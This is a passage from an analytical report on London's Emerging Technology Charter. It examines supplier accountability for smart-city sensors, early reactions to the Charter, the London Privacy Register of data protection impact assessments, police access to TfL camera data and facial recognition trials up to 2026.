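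Suppose a company offers the pedestrian-counting cameras to the borough in the earlier example. A local councillor sees the proposal in committee papers and asks what else the cameras can do and whether any images leave them. If all goes well, the supplier explains that the software does the counting inside the camera and deletes the images. The borough publishes the DPIA, and the supplier gives the next borough the same answers.

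The process fails if nobody questions the supplier. A small contract may never reach a committee, so councillors might not learn of the cameras until they appear on lamp posts. The process can also fail if the supplier declines to answer, perhaps because it regards its software as commercially confidential. The Charter gives the councillor no right to a reply and nobody to complain to. A resident could send the borough a freedom of information request, but the borough can release only what it holds and may withhold commercially sensitive material. If the price is good, the borough may buy the system without an answer. Residents who object later will probably blame the council, since few will have heard of the supplier.

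Contract terms would protect the borough better than the Charter. When LOTI wrote its guide, the South London Partnership, a group of five boroughs, was running one of London's largest smart city projects. For sensors that might capture personal information, the partnership's tenders required suppliers to disable or leave out features that could record faces or number plates, or track where people go. Its sample questions also ask bidders to confirm that they will not sell the data without the council's permission. The Charter only requires the borough to disclose that the cameras have these capabilities. A bidder that rejects the partnership's terms risks losing the contract, whether or not councillors are following the project.

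LOTI also advises boroughs to check whether they need new sensors. The GLA and its partners used anonymised phone data from O2 and card spending data from Mastercard to measure how busy more than 600 high streets were, without installing people counters on each one. A councillor relying on the Charter would ask why the borough was using cameras, but it might be better to ask whether the borough could buy or borrow the figures instead. The Charter has no general measure on that.

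### First reactions

Most of the early praise came from people and organisations involved in the work. When Khan commissioned the Charter in July 2020, the Greater London Authority quoted Jessica Rushworth of Digital Catapult, which had written the technology forecast behind it. Rushworth said the Charter would enhance London's position as "a responsible global innovation leader". The Authority also quoted Miranda Sharp, a member of the Smart London Board, who expected the Charter to reduce risk and uncertainty for technology companies.

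The next day Georgina Maratheftis of techUK called the plan "a welcome move" and offered the association's support, in a statement published in Wired-Gov's *Mayor of London calls for an Emerging Technologies Charter*. All three welcomed the idea before there was a public draft. Digital Catapult and techUK later hosted workshops on the text.

City Hall's launch announcement quoted one outside supporter, the technology strategist Rachel Coldicutt, who called the planned DPIA register "a real step forward". Coldicutt had previously run Doteveryone, the think tank that developed the consequence scanning method the Charter recommends, so her praise was well informed, but City Hall chose the quote and was unlikely to quote a critic. techUK was more neutral in its note on the launch. It described the Charter's contents, pointed out twice that it was voluntary, and said Blackwell planned to address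 this by working with LOTI to put the Charter into its smart city playbooks and by exploring turning it into a digital service.

Blackwell is the only source for the views of individual companies. He told Computer Weekly that many were very welcoming of the principles, but that some asked what London would do to "meet them halfway". According to the SmartCitiesWorld interview, parts of the business community wanted a strategy for making London more innovative and asked what they would get for solving the city's problems. Blackwell replied that they would get a clear framework, and that "we don't need additional incentives in play".

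The companies had some reason to expect more, because the Greater London Authority's first draft included a list of pledges to suppliers. Still, Blackwell's answer is partly convincing, because preparing one set of answers for 32 boroughs would save a supplier time and money. He had earlier told a Tech Monitor event that London should be more than "a collection of expensive pilots". But suppliers only get this benefit if the boroughs ask the same questions, which they are not obliged to do.

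Neither the boroughs nor London Councils, which represents them, appear to have responded publicly at the launch. The nearest thing to a borough view is LOTI's guide, written in about autumn 2021. It recommends the Charter but lists only three principles, omitting sustainability, so it was probably based on the June draft. Some of its advice is firmer than City Hall's. It tells boroughs to secure "full and free access" to the data that suppliers collect for them, which City Hall had cut from the Charter. It also tells them to share all non-personal data from smart street technology with the London Datastore, and describes publishing a DPIA as good practice even when the law does not require one.

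No London Assembly member is known to have responded either. The closest criticism was of the Public London Charter, a separate document that sets out the Mayor's principles for managing public spaces, including those that private developers control. In the London Assembly's *Mayor refuses to warn against private use of facial recognition* (2021), the Green member Zack Polanski complained that this charter only told operators of surveillance technology to comply with codes of practice. He wanted Khan to ban or strongly oppose facial recognition in these spaces and pointed to San Francisco's ban, although it covers the city's own departments and not private companies. The Emerging Technology Charter took a firmer line two months later, following the ICO's opinion.

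Some residents anticipated the problem of enforcement. In comments on the June draft, preserved by the Greater London Authority, one asked for a government minister other than the Home Secretary to take responsibility for the principles, because the Home Secretary's duties on crime and security might conflict with human rights safeguards. Another insisted that the principles "MUST apply to contracted out bodies too". City Hall did not give anyone that responsibility, and the final text encourages contractors to consider the principles but does not bind them.

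Computer Weekly, Tech Monitor and Wray quoted no privacy groups or academics on the Charter, and there seems to be no academic assessment from around the launch. Campaigners may have seen little to oppose in a voluntary text. Their silence was still awkward for City Hall, which relied on outsiders knowing the Charter well enough to use it.

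## The London Privacy Register and other use since 2021

Councillors and residents need to know what a system does to ask useful questions about it. City Hall's main practical step towards giving them that information is the London Privacy Register, which it opened as a trial version in summer 2024. The register also leaves a clearer public record than most uses of the Charter.

### The gap in the law

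Organisations do not have to publish their DPIAs, so outsiders generally had to make a freedom of information request to see one, often after the system was already running, Computer Weekly reported when the register opened. The ICO recommends publishing them but says organisations can remove sensitive details first.

The Mayor of London's *Facial Recognition* records one such request, about a system that the Mayor's policing office had approved for the Metropolitan Police. The system was for retrospective facial recognition, which searches for faces in stored images. The requester asked who would carry out the DPIA and whether anyone had done one by 28 September 2021, five days after the Charter was published. They also asked for copies of any that existed.

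Freedom of information law also covers only public bodies, so a shopping centre can ignore such a request. In March 2024 the Open Data Institute, which campaigns for wider access to data, proposed making publication of DPIAs compulsory. It also wanted the assessments to cover harm to different communities. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not make publication compulsory, so contributing to the register is still voluntary for organisations outside the GLA Group.

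### How the register works

City Hall promised the register when it launched the Charter in September 2021. The following March, Blackwell wrote that City Hall was creating "the UK's first city Privacy Register". The Greater London Authority's entry for the register in the national data catalogue dates from 22 February 2024, but the public launch came months later. *London creates privacy registry for data gathering technology* (Andrews, 2024) reported the launch on 7 August, almost three years after the promise.

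The Mayor of London's *London Privacy Register submission* sets out the procedure:

1. An organisation launches a trial, a product or a service for which it has a DPIA.
2. Someone with permission from the DPIA's owner fills in an online form, giving the type of technology and contact details.
3. City Hall holds the information as open data on the London Datastore and keeps the contact details private.

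The timing limits what residents can do with the information. An organisation should submit its DPIA at launch, when it has probably already signed a contract and installed the equipment. Residents can still use a trial's DPIA to argue about whether the project should go further. But if a service starts without a trial, they may first see the risks on the day it begins.

City Hall also does not describe any check on the quality of a DPIA before it goes on the register. The assessment is not independent, because the project's owner writes it, but publication lets other people find its weaknesses.

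The Mayor's office told the GLA Group to publish its DPIAs in the register as projects go live. This instruction is firmer than the Charter's recommendation, but it applies only to the GLA Group. Blackwell told Andrews that private landowners and businesses, such as shopping centres and supermarkets, were "under no obligation" but might want to publish as a matter of "corporate citizenship".

A Londoner who cannot find a DPIA can email City Hall and ask for its publication. The Chief Digital Officer then asks the organisation to publish it or explain why it won't. Unlike freedom of information requests, this procedure also covers private companies. However, it has no deadline or appeal, whereas a public body normally has 20 working days to answer a freedom of information request and the requester can complain to the ICO. City Hall also does not commit to publishing refusals, which would be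 the obvious way to put a company's reputation at stake.

### What the register contains

When the register launched, Computer Weekly named five of its DPIAs. A June 2026 copy of the Greater London Authority's Datastore page for the register lists two others.

| Subject of the DPIA | Organisation | When listed |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | Metropolitan Police | 2024 |
| Retrospective facial recognition | Metropolitan Police | 2024 |
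| Wi-fi data on the Underground | TfL | 2024 |
| TfL Go, a travel app | TfL | 2024 |
| Number-plate cameras for the Ultra Low Emission Zone | TfL | 2024 |
| Sharing of records on taxi and private hire drivers who were refused a licence or lost one | TfL | 2026 |
| University College London research on crowding and Covid-19 risk, using encrypted CCTV data | TfL | 2026 |

The count of seven is a minimum because the 2026 copy is probably incomplete. It omits all five of the earlier DPIAs, which City Hall would have had little reason to remove. The date of the newest entry is also uncertain. The national catalogue gives the last update as 22 September 2025, but that could be a routine change to the catalogue record rather than a new DPIA.

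All seven DPIAs come from two organisations that the Mayor oversees. At launch, City Hall planned to add local authorities, private landowners and others "in the coming months". In February 2026 the Greater London Authority still described the register as a beta, or trial version, and hoped to add local authorities and others "in coming months". Either recruitment had gone slowly or nobody had updated the page, and neither is a good sign for a service that depends on organisations sending in documents.

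The two entries from 2026 also show how loosely City Hall defines the register's scope. The register is meant to cover smart city projects that collect personal information in public spaces. TfL's taxi entry, filed under "Other", concerns a national database of licensing decisions. The entry may help a driver who has lost a licence, but it would not help somebody who wants to know what a camera on their street does.

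Both entries link to privacy pages on TfL's website. This is cheap to run and keeps City Hall from holding outdated copies. However, a reader may have to search the TfL page for the right document, and the links will break if TfL reorganises its site.

### Number-plate cameras and the police

A dispute over TfL's cameras shows how campaigners can use a DPIA. The cameras read number plates so that TfL can charge drivers in the Congestion Charge zone and the Ultra Low Emission Zone, where owners of more polluting vehicles pay to drive. The police also want to use this data.

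According to ITPro's *Legal challenge for Sadiq Khan over ANPR expansion, Met access to data*, the Metropolitan Police had had limited access to text data from the cameras since 2014. Campaigners said that a decision in May 2022 widened this to images, including the colour and make of vehicles and pictures of drivers. The law firm Bindmans threatened legal action on behalf of the Open Rights Group, the Green Assembly member Sian Berry and David Farbey. In its letter, the firm pointed out that TfL had itself raised concerns about the wider field of view of newer cameras in its 2020 DPIA.

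Khan refused to reverse the decision. But he said at Mayor's Question Time that there would have to be another DPIA before the police got access to any cameras in the expanded zone, and that he would then make a decision (Berry, *Mayor expresses doubt about sharing TfL camera data with Met*).

Transport for London (2022) drafted its DPIA for the expansion in October 2022, ten months before the planned start on 29 August 2023. In January 2025 the Metropolitan Police (2025) completed a separate DPIA on its access to TfL's cameras, and this is available on TfL's website. It states that the police had "no immediate plan" to request access to cameras added in TfL's 2021 upgrade or for the 2023 expansion, and that the assessment did not consider the privacy effects of using them. A driver in outer London can learn from it that, in early 2025, the police were not asking for data from the new cameras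 nearby. If the police ask later, campaigners can point out that this DPIA does not cover the request.

None of this depended on the register. The people involved included an Assembly member, a campaign group and a law firm, all of whom know how to find documents. A central list should be more useful to a resident who does not know whether to try TfL or the police, but it would need regular updating. TfL and the police produced at least three DPIAs on these cameras in about five years, and a resident who found only the first would be misled. City Hall asks for a submission at launch, but its instructions do not mention later versions.

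### Facial recognition since the register opened

The Metropolitan Police's two facial recognition DPIAs are probably the register's most important entries. The Charter's clause on biometric data does not cover the police, so publishing these documents is one of the few ways the Charter applies to police use.

In February 2026, about 18 months after the register opened, the Green Assembly member Zoë Garbett published *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, based on her own tracking of the police's operational use since 2020. Garbett (2026) calls it "the alternative story" to a report the police had issued the year before. A DPIA could not have answered the questions she was tracking, because it describes a planned use and its risks but does not record where the police take their cameras or what happens there. Garbett does not oppose technology in general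 and mentions its benefits in the NHS, where she used to work.

Biometric Update's *London police transparency push raises more facial recognition concerns* describes a new use, a six-month pilot in 2026 in which 100 Metropolitan Police officers can photograph a person during a stop and check their identity with a phone app. Under City Hall's instructions, a DPIA for a trial like this should appear on the register when the trial starts. Whether it appears on time would be a fair test of whether the register is being kept up to date.

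A second trial, at TfL stations, shows the limits of City Hall's authority. In August 2026 Transport for London (2026) announced its support for the British Transport Police's use of live facial recognition there. The software looks for people on a police watchlist, including those wanted for sexual offences, robbery and knife crime, and the stations are chosen using intelligence and crime data. TfL belongs to the GLA Group, but the British Transport Police is a national force outside the group and is not run by the Mayor, so City Hall's instruction to publish does not bind it. If the force controls the data, it is also responsible for the main DPIA. A passenger could use the register to ask for the DPIA's publication, but in that case Blackwell would have to write to the force.

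### A list of assessments, not of sensors

The residents who answered City Hall's 2020 survey had supported a public register of all sensors that collect data in London. The Privacy Register instead leaves out most devices that gather no personal data and includes some things that are not sensors in the street, such as the TfL Go app.

The Privacy Register lists projects rather than devices, and a single project can cover cameras across the whole city. The entries in the June 2026 copy give the organisation and the type of technology, but no location. A register of sensors would presumably list devices by location, so that a resident could look up the box on a particular lamp post.

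City Hall had practical reasons to choose the narrower list. Organisations already have to write DPIAs for high-risk projects, so publishing them takes little extra work. Somebody would have to create a register of sensors from scratch and correct it whenever a borough or landowner moved a device, and City Hall cannot make them report these moves. The narrower list also focuses on the projects that could do the most harm to privacy, but it does not identify individual devices or their owners.

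Signs in the street might be a better answer to that question than either list. LOTI's guide to smart city projects describes Digital Trust for Places and Routines, a free set of standard symbols that show passers-by what a system does, what data it collects and who can see the data. Boston was already using the symbols when LOTI wrote the guide. The Charter calls for an explanation in plain English but does not recommend any standard for signs.

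### LOTI's guide and other planned steps

LOTI quickly added the Charter to its guidance for boroughs, as Blackwell had planned. The guide has five principles of its own. The second covers openness and ethics, and its first recommended action is to use the Charter when designing a project.

The guide also tells boroughs to publish DPIAs on the London Datastore, but unlike the later register, it has them upload each DPIA to the page of the dataset it concerns, with a summary for the public. LOTI points out that this can reduce the number of freedom of information requests a council receives, which is a more practical incentive than anything in the Charter. It also recommends Dapian, a digital tool that helps staff without specialist training complete a DPIA. A borough could have followed this advice since 2021 without appearing in the Privacy Register, so a lack of borough entries there would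 not prove that boroughs keep their DPIAs secret.

The guide is good evidence that LOTI promoted the Charter, but weak evidence that boroughs used it. Its most detailed example, the South London Partnership's sensor project, took its security questions from the National Cyber Security Centre's advice. Camden was writing its own data charter with a panel of 20 to 30 residents. Westminster planned to ask residents which local problems technology might solve, and to seek out people over 65 and others who might not be online. Both councils' projects were consistent with the Charter's principles, but LOTI does not attribute either to the Charter.

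Blackwell had also wanted to explore turning the Charter into a digital service. Such a service could pick out the measures that apply to a project based on a buyer's answers to a few questions. The register's submission form and request procedure are the closest City Hall has come to this. The Charter itself was still an ordinary web page in July 2026.

City Hall planned to share the Charter with the Global Observatory on Urban AI, an international collection of city projects and policies on AI. The observatory's entry, *London's Emerging Technology Charter*, by the Barcelona research institute CIDOB, describes the Charter as the first of its kind among UK cities and summarises its four principles. The entry makes the Charter easier for other cities to find, but it is a single paragraph and does not cover whether the Charter has worked.

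### The Charter and its institutions in 2026

City Hall's website still lists the Charter as "Adopted" but gives it less prominence than the register. In January 2026, the Mayor of London's *Smart London*, City Hall's main page on the subject, featured the register but did not name the Charter. The page also still introduced the Chief Digital Officer's priorities for the 2021–24 mayoral term, so the omission may be due to neglect rather than policy.

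The Smart London Board, which supplied the Charter's working group, no longer exists. Its successor's members have included Aimee Reed, the Metropolitan Police's director of data, according to the Mayor of London's *Data for London Advisory Board*. UKAuthority's *Data for London Advisory Board begins work* reports that the Mayor's office said the new board would take on some of the old one's work. It is unclear whether that would include advising on a revision of the Charter.

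City Hall has also turned to making more data available, and launched the Data for London Library in July 2025. According to a statement in Think Digital Partners' *Mayor of London launches Data for London Library* (2025), the next priorities were to add more sources and make data-sharing agreements easier to navigate, partly because future AI systems will depend on good data. This fits the Charter's aim of sharing city data, but does little to help residents who are worried about a camera.

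Blackwell was still Chief Digital Officer in July 2026, according to the Mayor of London's *Theo Blackwell MBE*, and his work now includes preparing London for advances in AI. He oversaw the drafting of the Charter, and as Chief Digital Officer he also writes to organisations that have not published their DPIAs.
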